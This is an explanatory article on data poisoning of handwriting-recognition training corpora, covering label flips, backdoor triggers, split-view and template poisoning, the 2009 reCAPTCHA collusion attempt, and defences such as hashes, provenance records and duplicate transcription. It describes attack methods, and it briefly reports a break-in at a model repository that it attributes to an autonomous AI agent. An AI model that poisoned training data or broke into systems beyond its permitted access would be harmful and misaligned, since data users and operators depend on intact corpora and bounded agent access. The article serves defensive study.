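# Data poisoning of handwriting training corpora: how tampered samples and labels change a recogniser, and how they can be detected

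## How handwriting recognisers learn, and what an attacker can change

Handwriting recognition converts images of handwriting into digital text. Archives use it to make manuscripts searchable, and offices use it to enter handwritten forms into their records. Current recognisers are neural networks trained on a corpus that pairs each image of writing with the text it shows. Data poisoning is deliberate tampering with such a corpus to change how the trained recogniser behaves. An attacker who adds false pairs or alters existing ones may lower the recogniser's overall accuracy, make it misread particular inputs, or plant a hidden trigger that produces an output of the attacker's choice.

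Most experiments with deliberate attacks use images of single digits. Archives and offices mostly need to recognise whole lines of text, for which the closest evidence comes from work on accidental label errors, printed text and speech. How well the digit results apply to whole lines depends on how digit and line recognisers differ.

### Single characters and whole lines

A character classifier assigns one class, such as a digit, to an image of one character. Its best-known corpus is MNIST, a set of 70,000 handwritten digits from 1998. Each training sample is a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels with a label from 0 to 9. Cohen, Afshar and colleagues (2017) extended this format to letters in *EMNIST*. They took the 814,255 characters of NIST Special Database 19, written by more than 500 people, blurred each scan slightly, cropped it to the character, centred the result and shrank it to MNIST's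 size. One version of EMNIST has 62 classes, for the ten digits and both cases of every letter. Another has 47 because it merges the upper and lower case of fifteen letters whose two forms look alike, such as C and O.

MNIST is an easy task. Cohen and colleagues cite accuracies above 99.7%, or fewer than 30 mistakes on 10,000 test digits, and remark that at this level the labels themselves become questionable. This high accuracy is useful for poisoning research because even slight damage is noticeable.

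A line recogniser turns an image of one text line into a character sequence of variable length. Each training sample consists of a line image and its label, which is a transcription of the text. The transcription gives the characters in order but not their positions in the image, so the recogniser must learn which strokes belong to which character.

Three line corpora matter most in what follows. IAM contains modern English handwriting, and its home page, *IAM Handwriting Database*, lists 657 writers, 1,539 pages and 13,353 text lines. KHATT contains modern Arabic handwriting by about 1,000 writers. Muharaf contains Arabic manuscripts from the early 19th to the early 21st century, including letters, poems and church records. According to *Different Strokes for Different Folks* (2026), three of Muharaf's creators transcribed its 36,311 lines, of which 24,495 are public.

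### Prediction, loss, update

Training repeats one short cycle. The network first makes a prediction: for a digit image, a probability for each of the ten classes. A loss function then turns the gap between the prediction and the stored label into a number. The usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the stored label. Finally the training program computes the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which each weight of the network would raise the loss fastest, and moves every weight a small step the other way:

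new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

Suppose the image shows a 7 and the network gives 7 a probability of 0.9. With the correct label, the loss is about 0.11 and the weights barely change. If someone has changed the label to 1, and the network gives 1 a probability of 0.02, the loss is about 3.9 and the update makes the network more likely to read this image as a 1. The program judges correctness only by the stored label, so it learns from a false label in the same way as from a true one.

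In practice, each update averages over a small batch of samples, and a full pass through the corpus is an epoch. Al-azzawi, Barney and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Label Error Detection Framework Applied to Arabic-Script HTR Datasets*, trained line recognisers in batches of 16 for at most 800 epochs, stopping early if the error on a separate validation set did not improve for 20 epochs. The validation lines never enter the loss, but the error on them determines which version of the network is kept, so tampering with them can also affect the recogniser, though less directly.

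Training on lines follows the same cycle, but the loss has to work without the characters' positions. With connectionist temporal classification (CTC), the network divides the image into narrow vertical slices and outputs, for each slice, a probability for every character and for an extra "blank" symbol. An alignment assigns one symbol to each slice. Merging repeated symbols and then deleting the blanks turns an alignment into text, so "hh-eey", where "-" is the blank, becomes "hey". CTC adds up the probabilities of all alignments that yield the stored transcription, and training raises that sum.

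In an encoder-decoder recogniser, an encoder converts the image into visual features, and a decoder produces the text one piece at a time, basing each piece on the image and the text so far. During training, the decoder receives the preceding characters from the stored transcription instead of its own output, a practice known as teacher forcing. A false character in a transcription is therefore used twice, as the correct output at that point and as context for the characters after it. *Handwritten Text Recognition* (Garrido-Munoz, Rios-Vila and Calvo-Zaragoza, 2025) describes hybrids that train on a weighted sum of both losses.

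### Counting a line recogniser's errors

Unlike a classifier's answer, a line recogniser's output can be nearly right, so researchers use the character error rate (CER), which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the output into the reference text, divided by the length of the reference. For example, if the reference is "paid 70 pounds", which has 14 characters including spaces, and the output is "paid 10 pound", correcting it takes one substitution (1 to 7) and one insertion (the final s), so the CER is 2/14, or 14.3%. For a whole test set, researchers usually add up the edits over all lines and divide by the total length of the references.

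Character error rate (CER) counts a wrong digit in an amount of money the same as a missing s. An attack that changed only the amounts in a few documents would barely change the average CER over a test set, however much it harmed the people named in those documents.

The character error rate (CER) can exceed 100%, because a recogniser may output far more text than the line contains. It also depends on how one normalises the output and the reference transcription before comparing them. Almarshad, Alamri and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Modern-Handwriting Warm-Up Help Historical Arabic OCR?*, scored one set of Arabic outputs at 84.46% CER before removing diacritics and unifying variant letter forms, and at 78.59% afterwards.

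Their main experiment helps show whether a rise in CER can indicate poisoning. They compared training on Muharaf alone with training on KHATT first and then Muharaf, in four separately configured runs. The estimated effect of adding KHATT ranged from lowering CER by 17.64 points to raising it by 14.52. Both extremes came from flawed runs. In one, the learning rate differed between the two conditions, and the other started from a downloaded model with undisclosed training data. In the two runs without these flaws, CER changed by less than one point. A ten-point rise may well come from an ordinary training setting, so CER is useful evidence of tampering only when the settings stay fixed.

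### The recognisers in use in 2025 and 2026

Small CTC recognisers remain competitive where the corpus is modest. Al-azzawi and colleagues trained one such recogniser, a CRNN, in which a convolutional network extracts visual features and a recurrent network processes them in sequence. It reached a CER of 8.46% on KHATT and 10.11% on Muharaf without synthetic data. Working tools for manuscripts also rely on trainable recognisers. *Beyond Recognition* (2026) describes eScriptorium, an open interface in which users can transcribe pages, correct the output and train the Kraken recognition engine.

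On IAM, larger encoder-decoder and decoder-only networks have the lowest error rates. *Scaling State-Space Models from Lines to Paragraphs* (2026) lists test CERs of 3.2% to 5.8% for CTC recognisers, 2.89% for the largest version of TrOCR, an encoder-decoder network, and 2.26% for DRetHTR, a newer decoder-only network. Such networks are trained on a great deal of other material before IAM. Garrido-Munoz and colleagues report that TrOCR's developers first trained it on 684 million generic text lines and then on 17.9 million synthetic handwritten ones. IAM's training lines amount to about 0.001% of that total. The share of tampered samples is therefore hard to interpret unless the training stage is specified.

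The newest group consists of vision-language models, general-purpose networks that are trained on images and text together and respond to a written prompt. They can transcribe handwriting without dedicated training. Ayllon, Gandia and Calvo-Zaragoza (2026), in *Exploring In-Context Learning for Handwritten Text Recognition*, tested four open models, Qwen3-VL, Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 4 and Kimi-VL, without changing their weights. With only an instruction in the prompt, the average CER on IAM was 17.68%. Adding one example line with its transcription lowered it to 9.96%, and sixteen examples lowered it to 5.36%. When the single example was the worst of 30 random draws for each image, the average was 24.20%, worse than with no example. The examples were genuine. Adding a false one would be prompt tampering rather than poisoning, because no training takes place.

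*WildHandBench* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, with 500 documents of free text, tables and formulas. Two thirds of the documents are in simplified Chinese. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 18 models, at 71.85%, while people working without aids scored 77.09%. Zhang and colleagues called an error prior-driven when a separate language model assigned a higher probability to the wrong text than to the correct text, or when the output contained text with no counterpart on the page. Between 63% and 91% of the models' errors were prior-driven, compared with 49% of human errors. Wrong output from these models tends to read smoothly, which makes errors harder for a proofreader to notice, including any that an attacker planted.

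Vision-language models can also learn from handwriting corpora, so the contents of a corpus matter to them too. Almarshad and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, continuing its training on 1,000 lines of KHATT and then 1,000 lines of Muharaf. This lowered its CER on a sample of Muharaf test lines from about 80% to 45%. (They present this as a small-scale trial, well short of what the model might reach.) Muharaf also appears in the dataset list of *CHURRO* (2025), an open-weight vision-language model for historical text, and is the main line-level benchmark in *When Do VLMs Help Arabic Manuscript OCR?* (2026). Because there are so few transcribed corpora, researchers reuse them, and a tampered line in a popular one could reach many recognisers.

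### What the attacker wants, can do and knows

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, distinguishes attacks by their goal. An indiscriminate attack aims to raise the error on ordinary inputs in general. A targeted attack aims to cause errors only on chosen inputs, such as getting one particular image of a 7 classified as a 1. A backdoor attack aims to make the recogniser learn to give the attacker's chosen output whenever an image contains a certain feature, called the trigger, such as a small mark in the corner. A recogniser with a backdoor can perform normally on every input without the trigger, so its average accuracy may not reveal the attack. Researchers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of attacked test inputs for which the recogniser gives the attacker's output.

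Cinà and colleagues also ask whether the attacker needs a specific wrong answer or would accept any. A digit has nine possible wrong answers, while a line of text has vastly more. These include a transcription that is correct except for a single name or number, which has no equivalent in digit classification.

Attackers also differ in what they can change, depending on how samples get into the corpus. Some can only add new pairs of image and label. Others can change the labels of existing samples and leave the images alone, which for a classifier is called a label flip. Others can alter the images. The difference affects detection. A person who compares image and label can spot a flipped label on a legible digit, but in a clean-label attack every tampered sample carries a label that a human would accept, and the manipulation is entirely in the image or in the choice of samples. In all of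 these cases the victim still runs the training. Cinà and colleagues treat separately the case where an untrusted third party trains the model, since that party could change much more than the data.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole system, including the training data and the network's weights. Few real attackers would know this much, and researchers use the setting mainly as a worst case for testing defences. In a black-box transfer attack, the attacker collects similar data, trains a substitute network, designs the poison against it and hopes that the poison also works on the real network. This is fairly easy for handwriting because the main corpora and many of the models are public. Some targeted attacks also require the attacker to know in advance the exact image that the victim will submit, and Cinà and colleagues do not expect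 these attacks to work on other images of the same class. A plain label flip requires no knowledge of the network.

### Poisoning rate and the size of the corpora

The poisoning rate is the number of tampered samples as a share of all training samples. If an attacker adds *p* tampered samples to *n* clean ones, the rate is *p*/(*n* + *p*). Adding 600 false digits to MNIST's 60,000 training images gives 600/60,600, or 0.99%. If the attacker instead alters 600 of the existing images or labels, the total stays at 60,000 and the rate is exactly 1%. The difference grows with the number of tampered samples. With 30,000 of them, the rate is 50% if the attacker alters existing samples and 33% if the attacker adds new ones.

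The table shows how many samples an attacker would alter in place to poison 1% of each dataset. The dataset sizes come from Cohen and colleagues for the characters, *HTR-ConvText* (2025) for IAM, and Al-azzawi and colleagues for KHATT and Muharaf.

| Corpus | One sample | Training | Validation | Test | 1% of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | digit, 10 classes | 60,000 | none separate | 10,000 | 600 |
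| EMNIST Balanced | digit or letter, 47 classes | 112,800 | within training | 18,800 | 1,128 |
| EMNIST By_Class | digit or letter, 62 classes | 697,932 | none separate | 116,323 | 6,979 |
| IAM | English line | 6,482 | 976 | 2,915 | 65 |
| KHATT, unique texts | Arabic line | 4,837 | 938 | 967 | 48 |
| Muharaf, public part | Arabic line | 22,091 | 1,069 | 1,334 | 221 |

The line corpora exist in several versions. Almarshad and colleagues used a KHATT release with 9,497 training lines, so 1% is 95 lines. Some IAM studies train on 6,161 lines.

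One percent of IAM is 65 lines, which one person could retype in an afternoon. A line holds much more than an MNIST digit image does, averaging between eight and nine words in IAM. An attacker who changed one word in each of those 65 lines would poison 1% of the lines but about 0.12% of the words. The same percentage can mean very different amounts of false text, so a poisoning rate measured on MNIST has no single equivalent for a corpus of lines.

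## How tampered samples enter a corpus, and the checks at the point of entry

Retyping 65 lines is little work for anyone with access to the corpus, so the risk depends largely on who has access. Tampered samples could come from the volunteers or paid workers who transcribe pages, or from datasets that researchers download, images they collect from the web and synthetic lines they generate with software. They could also come from users, since some systems keep learning from them after release. No confirmed case of deliberate tampering with a handwriting corpus by any of these routes seems to have been reported. The closest is a 2009 attempt to corrupt transcriptions of printed words, which almost certainly failed.

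### Transcription by strangers: reCAPTCHA

A CAPTCHA is a website security check that asks visitors to type distorted characters which software cannot read. In 2008, *reCAPTCHA*, by von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, described a free service that replaced the random characters with words from scanned books and newspapers, so visitors transcribed text as they completed the check. Within a year, people had deciphered more than 440 million words. Much of the material came from the Internet Archive, according to Scientific American's *If You Use the Web, You May Have Already Been Enlisted*, and the New York Times used the service to digitise its back issues, dating back to 1851.

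Two optical character recognition (OCR) programs first read each page. If they disagreed on a word, or if the word was not in an English dictionary, the service showed it to visitors as an "unknown word". The service also showed a "control word" whose answer it already had, and put the two words in random order. A visitor who typed the control word correctly passed the check, and the service recorded the other answer as a guess at the unknown word.

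If the first three guesses matched each other and differed from both OCR readings, the service accepted the guessed word and used it as a control word for other visitors. When the guesses disagreed, the service asked more people and counted votes, giving each person one vote and each OCR program half a vote. An answer needed at least 2.5 votes, so two matching guesses were enough if one of the programs agreed. About 68% of words needed only two human answers. On 50 newspaper articles, von Ahn and colleagues measured a word accuracy of 99.1%, compared with 83.5% for an OCR program alone.

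The control words were a possible weak point because their answers also came from visitors. Von Ahn and colleagues judged it infeasible for an attacker to submit bogus answers in bulk, since a program guessing at random would have to guess three different control words correctly, with odds of one in 10<sup>15</sup>. That argument doesn't cover people, who can read the control word, type it correctly and lie about the other word.

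### The 2009 Time poll

In April 2009 a group of users of the message board 4chan tried this. They had written programs that voted automatically in Time magazine's online poll of influential people, to make the first letters of the top 21 names spell out a message. About two weeks before the result, Time added reCAPTCHA to the poll and the programs stopped working. Music Machinery's *moot wins, Time Inc. loses*, a blog account with comments from the group and reCAPTCHA's staff, describes what they did next.

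They first tried to read the images with OCR and gave up after a few days. They then planned to type the control word correctly and always enter the same obscene word for the unknown one, until so many unknown words carried this answer that a program could pass the check by typing it. They set out to corrupt the transcriptions mainly as a way to vote, and the prospect of the word appearing in digitised books for years was a bonus. When this plan failed too, they voted by hand, and learned to recognise the control word by its appearance so that they usually had to type only one word.

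The account shows no damage to any transcription. It also gives no count of the false answers, only of the roughly 200,000 votes the group submitted after Time added the check. Luis von Ahn, who led reCAPTCHA, replied that the service handled over 400 million CAPTCHAs a week and that the group would have needed at least 100 times more answers to succeed. Its chief engineer, Ben Maurer, added that each word went to several people and that filters looked for users who always typed offensive answers. A commenter pointed out that "cabbage" would have worked just as well as an offensive word, and Maurer answered that the offensive-word filter was only one of several. These assurances come from the people who ran the service, not from an independent audit, but simple arithmetic supports them.

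### How many colluders it takes

Suppose a share *f* of all recorded answers comes from colluders who give the same wrong word, and each answer to a given unknown word is an independent draw from that pool. The first three guesses then all come from colluders with probability *f*³. This is the chance that the false word becomes a control word. The false word can also win a disputed vote. If honest visitors all type the right word, and neither OCR program agrees with either side, the first answer to collect three votes wins, and the colluders' chance of getting there first is

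*f*³ × (1 + 3(1 − *f*) + 6(1 − *f*)²)

The three terms in the brackets stand for no honest vote, one honest vote or two honest votes arriving before the third false one.

| Share of answers from colluders | First three guesses all false (*f*³) | False word reaches three votes first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 2.7% | 16.3% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 50% |

Voting works well against a small minority of colluders and stops working as their share of the answers approaches half. Colluders would benefit from choosing a false word that matches one program's misreading, because it then needs only two human votes. If colluders give a fraction *f* of the answers, the first two guesses both come from them with probability *f*², or 1% at *f* = 10%.

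Even if all 200,000 submissions of 2009 had carried the obscene word and arrived in a single week, *f* would have been 0.05% and *f*³ about one in eight billion. At the 2008 rate of some 28 million words a week, the expected number of false control words would be far below one. With 100 times as many submissions, *f* would have been 5%, giving about 3,500 false control words a week without a filter. Von Ahn's factor of 100 therefore looks about right.

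This assumes the answers are independent, which is plausible when a service hands out millions of words at random but much less so in a small archive project. If one group transcribes a whole box of letters, its members may supply every answer for those pages and none elsewhere. With 10% of all answers, they could falsify 10% of the lines instead of 0.1%. One person with three accounts could do the same if the project lets all three answer for the same line. Honest transcribers' errors aren't independent either, because a badly formed 7 may look like a 1 to all of them.

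Paid transcription has the same weakness, and the share of careless workers may be large. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, cites research in which 25% to 35% of responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, looked suspicious or unreliable. That figure describes general data quality on the platform, not malice. Careless workers rarely outvote a correct answer because they make different mistakes, whereas colluders submit the same wrong answer. Hershkovitz suggests that 3% to 5% of annotators acting together could significantly change a model's behaviour, but this is an inference from other work, and under the voting rule above almost none of such a group's false transcriptions would be accepted. The group could do much more damage in a project that accepts each transcription from a single person. An employee or contractor with write access to the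 corpus could alter it directly, without having to outvote anyone.

### Public repositories, web images and synthetic lines

Most researchers never see the transcribers and download the finished corpus from a repository, which is an obvious place to tamper with it. In July 2026 intruders broke into Hugging Face, the largest repository for machine learning. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) reports that the break-in began with a malicious dataset, which exploited two flaws in the company's processing pipeline to run code on its servers. The intruders collected credentials and reached some internal datasets. At the time of disclosure the company had found no evidence of tampering with public datasets or models, so this is not a documented case of poisoning. However, stolen credentials with write access to a popular corpus could let someone replace a few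 of its transcriptions.

An attacker can also upload an altered copy of a corpus under a similar name and wait for people to download it. Hershkovitz describes this trick for models, and nothing would prevent it for datasets. KHATT and IAM already circulate in several versions, so a copy with a slightly different line count wouldn't look odd.

Some web-scale datasets contain only web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed how an attacker can change the images after the list is compiled. When a domain name expires, the attacker can buy it and put a different image at the listed address, while the caption stays the same. The researchers called this split-view poisoning because the dataset's maintainer and its later users see different content. For $60 a year,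 an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

To measure how many people this would reach, Carlini and colleagues bought several expired domains per dataset, served no images from them and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a separate test on their own machines, they replaced 1,000 LAION images, a poisoning rate of 0.00025%, and trained a model that matches images with captions. The model misclassified a chosen image 60% of the time. They also looked for real attacks by searching two datasets for domains that had changed owner and images. The only match belonged to a domain squatter serving advertisements.

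The standard handwriting corpora come as finished files of images and transcriptions, so split-view poisoning does not affect them. It is a risk for the general image collections that vision-language models learn from, and for any new corpus assembled from links to archive websites. In such a corpus, an attacker could replace the image of a line but not its transcription, which would leave the new image with a wrong label.

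Carlini and colleagues' other attack relies on timing. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its articles on a predictable schedule, so an attacker can make a false edit shortly before a snapshot, and the snapshot will keep it even if an editor reverts it an hour later. The researchers estimated, without making any edits themselves, that this could work for 6.5% of English articles. An open transcription project that exports its data on fixed dates would have the same problem.

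Tampered samples could enter a corpus through synthetic handwriting, though no such attack is known so far. A generator renders a text in a handwriting-like font or style and stores the text as the transcription, usually without anyone reading the result. If someone swapped the shapes of 1 and 7 in one font file, every line in that font containing either digit would be mislabelled. Hershkovitz warns that a compromised synthetic-data service could pass biased data to many customers at once. Mismatches between image and text also arise without an attacker, as happened when software aligned transcriptions with line images for the Bullinger corpus of 16th-century letters.

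### Systems that learn from their users

A signature verifier decides whether a signature belongs to the person who claims it by comparing it with a template made from that person's earlier signatures. Because handwriting changes with age, an adaptive verifier adds newly accepted signatures to the template or replaces old ones with them. These changes can happen without anyone reviewing them, so an attacker could get tampered signatures into the template.

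In a toy example, a verifier places every signature on a line, with the genuine user's template at 0 and the attacker's natural signature at 10. The verifier accepts anything within 3 of the template and then moves the template halfway towards the accepted sample. The attacker first submits a forgery at 3, which moves the template to 1.5, then one at 4.5, which moves it to 3, and so on. After five forgeries the template is at 7.5. The verifier now accepts the attacker's natural signature, which is only 2.5 away, and rejects the genuine user's, which is still at 0.

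Biggio, Didaci and colleagues (2013) demonstrated this on faces in *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates*. A suitable sequence of fake faces could let an attacker impersonate a user without needing any more fakes, and could even lock the user out. Earlier work had assumed one template per user and an attacker with extensive knowledge of the system, but the 2013 paper showed that the attack also works with several templates and under more realistic conditions. *Biometric Backdoors* (2019) extended the attack to neural networks, for an attacker who knows the network but not the victim's template. The attack hardly changed the system's overall error rates, but a dedicated detector could stop it without blocking genuine updates.

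Template poisoning remains a possibility for signatures. Hafemann, Sabourin and Oliveira (2019), in *Characterizing and evaluating adversarial examples for Offline Handwritten Signature Verification*, list both the training of each user's classifier and the template update as points of attack, but their experiments alter the signatures submitted for checking, not the templates. They found it much harder to get a forgery accepted than to get a genuine signature rejected. Since template poisoning needs a series of accepted forgeries, it may be harder with signatures than with faces, but these experiments did not test that.

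Tampered samples can also enter through users' corrections, if a recogniser retrains on them, or through federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. In one real case, in 2016, users rapidly changed the behaviour of Microsoft's chatbot Tay just by talking to it.

### File hashes and provenance records

*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain, recommends that curators publish a cryptographic hash of all raw data and that users check it on download. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file into a short code, and changing a single letter of a transcription produces a different code. If the codes differ, the user should discard the file.

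The check shows only that the file has not changed since someone computed its hash. If a transcriber typed a false name before then, the hash will still match. An intruder who can replace both the file and the published hash can also defeat the check, which is why the NSA recommends digital signatures as well. The check also protects users only if they run it. Two of the older face datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined came with hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one verified them.

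Hash checks can also reject a lot of good data. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 copy of a dataset of 3.3 million captioned images with the versions online in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still available, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash, mostly because websites had resized or re-encoded the rest. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes to an image, would keep more of them, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that passes it. This problem mostly disappears for a corpus distributed as one fixed archive file, so its publishers have little reason not to provide a hash.

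A provenance record states where each sample came from, who transcribed it and who changed it later. The NSA recommends an append-only record, in which people sign their revisions and add corrections as new entries, keeping the old ones. The record is most useful after someone discovers that a transcriber falsified a line, because the curator can then find and recheck everything else from that account. But a complete and accurate record can still describe a false transcription, and the NSA cautions that metadata alone cannot establish whether content is true. The record also cannot show whether the person using an account was its owner.

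The NSA's guidance on monitoring is less convincing for adaptive systems. It treats gradual change as a sign of natural drift and abrupt change as a sign of attack, but template poisoning works through gradual change.

### Duplicate transcription and limits per contributor

Only a second look at the image can reveal that a transcription was false from the start. In the "key and verify" method, two people type the same text independently and someone resolves the differences. According to von Ahn and colleagues, the method usually comes with a guarantee that more than 99% of words are correct. Two professionals produced the reference transcriptions for the team's own test, and these still contained 189 errors in 24,080 words.

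Transcribing everything twice roughly doubles the work, so a project may prefer to repeat only a random sample. If it rechecks a share *s* of the lines, and the second transcriber is honest and careful, the chance of missing all of *k* tampered lines is about (1 − *s*)<sup>*k*</sup>. A 5% sample of IAM's 6,482 training lines is 324 lines. If 65 lines were tampered with, the sample would include at least one of them with a probability of about 96%. If the attacker altered one amount of money in a single line, the probability would be 5%. Sampling therefore works reasonably well against broad sabotage but poorly against a precise attack. Neither sampling nor full duplication helps if the transcribers collude, or if the transcription is correct and the attacker has manipulated the image.

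Limits per contributor restrict how much of the corpus any one account can supply, and can also prevent the same person from answering twice for the same line. The limit has to be low to contain the damage from one dishonest transcriber, since even 1% of IAM is 64 lines. One person with ten accounts could supply ten times as much, so the limit is only as effective as the check on who holds the accounts. In a project with only a few volunteers, a limit that low would also block most of the honest work, and requiring a second transcriber for each line would probably use their time better.

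## What wrong labels do to a character classifier

If an attacker gets false labels past these checks and into a corpus of digits, the damage depends at least as much on which images are mislabelled as on how many. A classifier can learn MNIST reasonably well even when most of the labels are wrong, if the errors are random. But changing the labels of a few dozen similar-looking images may be enough to change how it classifies one style of 4.

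### Scattered flips

Take a corpus with *K* classes in which someone replaces a share η of the labels and spreads the wrong ones evenly over the other *K* − 1 classes. Among the images of any one digit, the correct label then has a share of 1 − η, and each wrong label has a share of η/(*K* − 1). The correct label remains the most frequent as long as

1 − η > η/(*K* − 1), or equivalently η < (*K* − 1)/*K*

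For ten digits the limit is 90%. At η = 80%, 20% of the sevens carry the label 7, while each of the nine wrong labels appears on only 8.9% of them. A classifier that gives every image the most frequent label among similar images would still read the sevens correctly.

*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) proves that, given enough data, a classifier can tolerate evenly spread errors up to this limit, and *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) proves the same limit for a newer training objective. *Label Noise* (2024) gives a more general condition for tasks in which every image has one right answer: wrong labels do no lasting harm if and only if, for every possible image, the correct label is more probable than any other single label. In the paper's simulations, accuracy stayed close to the best possible until the errors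 passed the threshold, and then fell sharply. Because the condition has to hold for every image, an attacker can break it by targeting only some images.

### Flips from one class to another

MNIST's training set contains 5,842 fours. If an attacker relabels 2,922 of them as nines, only 2,920 keep the correct label, and 9 becomes the majority label among images of a 4. This changes 4.9% of the training set's labels. The same number of wrong labels scattered over all ten digits would leave about 95% of each digit's labels correct. An attacker who can only add samples would need 5,843 extra fours labelled 9 to make 9 the majority label, a poisoning rate of 8.9%. This is about twice as many samples because relabelling removes a correct label as well as adding a wrong one.

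An attacker who targets only one style of 4 needs even less than 4.9%. Some people close the top of a 4, which makes it look more like a 9. Suppose a tenth of the fours, or 584, are closed. If the classifier's answer for a closed 4 depends mainly on other closed fours, flipping 293 of their labels to 9 is enough to change its answer for that style. Genuine nines of a similar shape lower the number further. If the images most similar to a certain closed 4 are 80 fours and 20 nines, the attacker needs 31 flips among them, compared with 41 if the nines were absent.

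| What the attacker wants to change on MNIST | Flips needed for a majority | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|
| All digits, wrong labels spread evenly | just over 54,000 | 90% |
| All digits, each relabelled as one other digit | just over 30,000 | 50% |
| All fours, relabelled as nines | 2,922 | 4.9% |
| A style with 584 fours | 293 | 0.49% |
| A style with 50 fours | 26 | 0.04% |

The smallest attacks in the table change the reading of very few test digits, which may be all the attacker wants. Mislabelling samples written in a particular style can also create a backdoor that the style triggers.

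### Networks that memorise

These thresholds assume a learner that gives similar images the most common label among them. Networks do this only partly. A large network has enough weights to fit each training label individually, including the wrong ones, which is called memorisation.

An extreme case is a classifier that copies the label of the single most similar training image. If 20% of the labels are wrong, it misreads about 20% of the test digits, even though the limit for evenly spread errors is 90%. With the same error rate in the labels, a classifier that takes a majority vote among the 15 most similar images errs less than 0.5% of the time, provided all 15 show the same digit. A network that memorises some labels and pools others would fall between the two, so flips can do harm well below the limit.

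The usual loss function, cross-entropy (the negative logarithm of the probability *p* of the stored label), contributes to this. Its slope with respect to *p* is −1/*p*, so it is steepest for the labels to which the network assigns the lowest probability, and false labels are often among them. In the earlier example of a 7 relabelled as a 1, the slope has a size of 50 for the false label (*p* = 0.02), compared with about 1.1 for the correct one (*p* = 0.9). Kurucu, Kumbasar and colleagues (2025) warn in *Introducing Fractional Classification Loss for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* that this raises the risk of overfitting to wrong labels. An alternative loss, the mean absolute error, has the same slope for every sample and is provably robust to evenly spread errors, but networks trained with it learn slowly and may never fit the correct labels well. The loss that Kurucu and colleagues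 propose adjusts itself between the two during training.

Cross-entropy's weakness is consistent with the 90% limit. With unlimited data, a flexible network trained on cross-entropy would learn the label frequencies. At η = 80% it would give the correct digit a probability of 20% and each other digit 8.9%. The probability for the correct digit is far too low, but it is still the highest. With limited data, the network can lower its loss further by fitting individual false labels, which changes some of its answers.

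### A hundred random labels for every clean one

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) tested how far real networks follow the most common label. They kept a fixed set of correctly labelled MNIST images and, for each one, added as many as 100 samples with labels drawn at random from all ten digits. At 100 random labels per clean one, a convolutional network with four layers was 91% accurate on correctly labelled test digits. A perceptron, which has no hidden layers, was about 40% accurate.

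A random label is right one time in ten, so with 100 random labels for every clean one, 11 of every 101 labels are correct and each of the nine wrong digits gets 10. This makes 89.1% of the labels wrong. Adding more random labels would bring that share closer to the 90% limit but never past it.

The network can learn from such a small surplus because each update averages over a batch. The random labels in a batch pull the weights in different directions and roughly cancel out, while the correct ones pull the same way. Consistent with this, batches of 256 samples gave better results than batches of 32. Rolnick and colleagues also simulated an infinitely large batch by replacing the random labels with their average effect on the loss, and accuracy then no longer fell as the noise increased.

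The network needed more clean data as the proportion of random labels rose. To reach 90% accuracy, it needed about 2,000 correctly labelled samples when there were 10 randomly labelled samples for each clean one (22,000 samples in total), and about 10,000 when there were 50 (510,000 in total). Losing clean samples reduced accuracy more than gaining noisy ones, which again gives an attacker who can overwrite existing labels an advantage over one who can only add mislabelled samples.

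In another experiment, with 20 noisy labels per clean one, some wrong labels were more common than others. Accuracy stayed close to its level with evenly spread noise until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the correct one. This supports the majority threshold for flips from one class to another, but doesn't test it for a single handwriting style, because the false labels depended only on which digit an image showed, not on how it was written.

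The 91% accuracy should be read with caution. It leaves an error rate of 9%, about thirty times that of the best MNIST classifiers. The researchers also chose the best of four learning rates for each noise level, and the best rate fell as the noise rose. Someone who didn't know about the tampering would have no reason to lower it. Memorisation also had little chance to do harm, because the noisy samples reused the clean images, and no network can fit many different labels for the same image. The researchers checked this with 2,500 clean labels and found essentially the same accuracy when the noisy samples were other MNIST images. But the training set has only enough other images for 23 per clean one, so the check cannot cover the ratio of 100. Rolnick and colleagues also stress that all of these errors were random.

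### Choosing which labels to flip

Research on deliberate label flips began with simpler learners, mainly the support vector machine (SVM). An SVM separates two classes with a boundary placed as far as possible from the training samples on either side, while allowing a few samples to fall on the wrong side. A linear kernel gives a flat boundary, while a radial basis function (RBF) kernel lets the boundary curve around small groups of samples.

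*Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2011) compared random label flips with flips chosen by an attacker. According to the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), the chosen flips worked even against learners trained to withstand wrong labels. Such training often assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong, but an attacker need not spread the flips evenly. Even random flips can shift an SVM more than the majority argument would suggest, because, according to *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020), its loss function does not tolerate evenly spread errors.

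The most harmful set of label flips is hard to find because each flip changes the effect of the others, and there are more than 7 × 10<sup>30</sup> ways to choose 20 labels out of 300. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, therefore looked for flipped labels that an SVM trained on clean data fits badly but one trained on the flipped data fits well. Their method, ALFA, starts with the clean SVM, picks the flips that best meet this goal for the current boundary, recomputes the boundary with those flips, and repeats. It usually settles after five to ten rounds, which took about three seconds for 300 samples.

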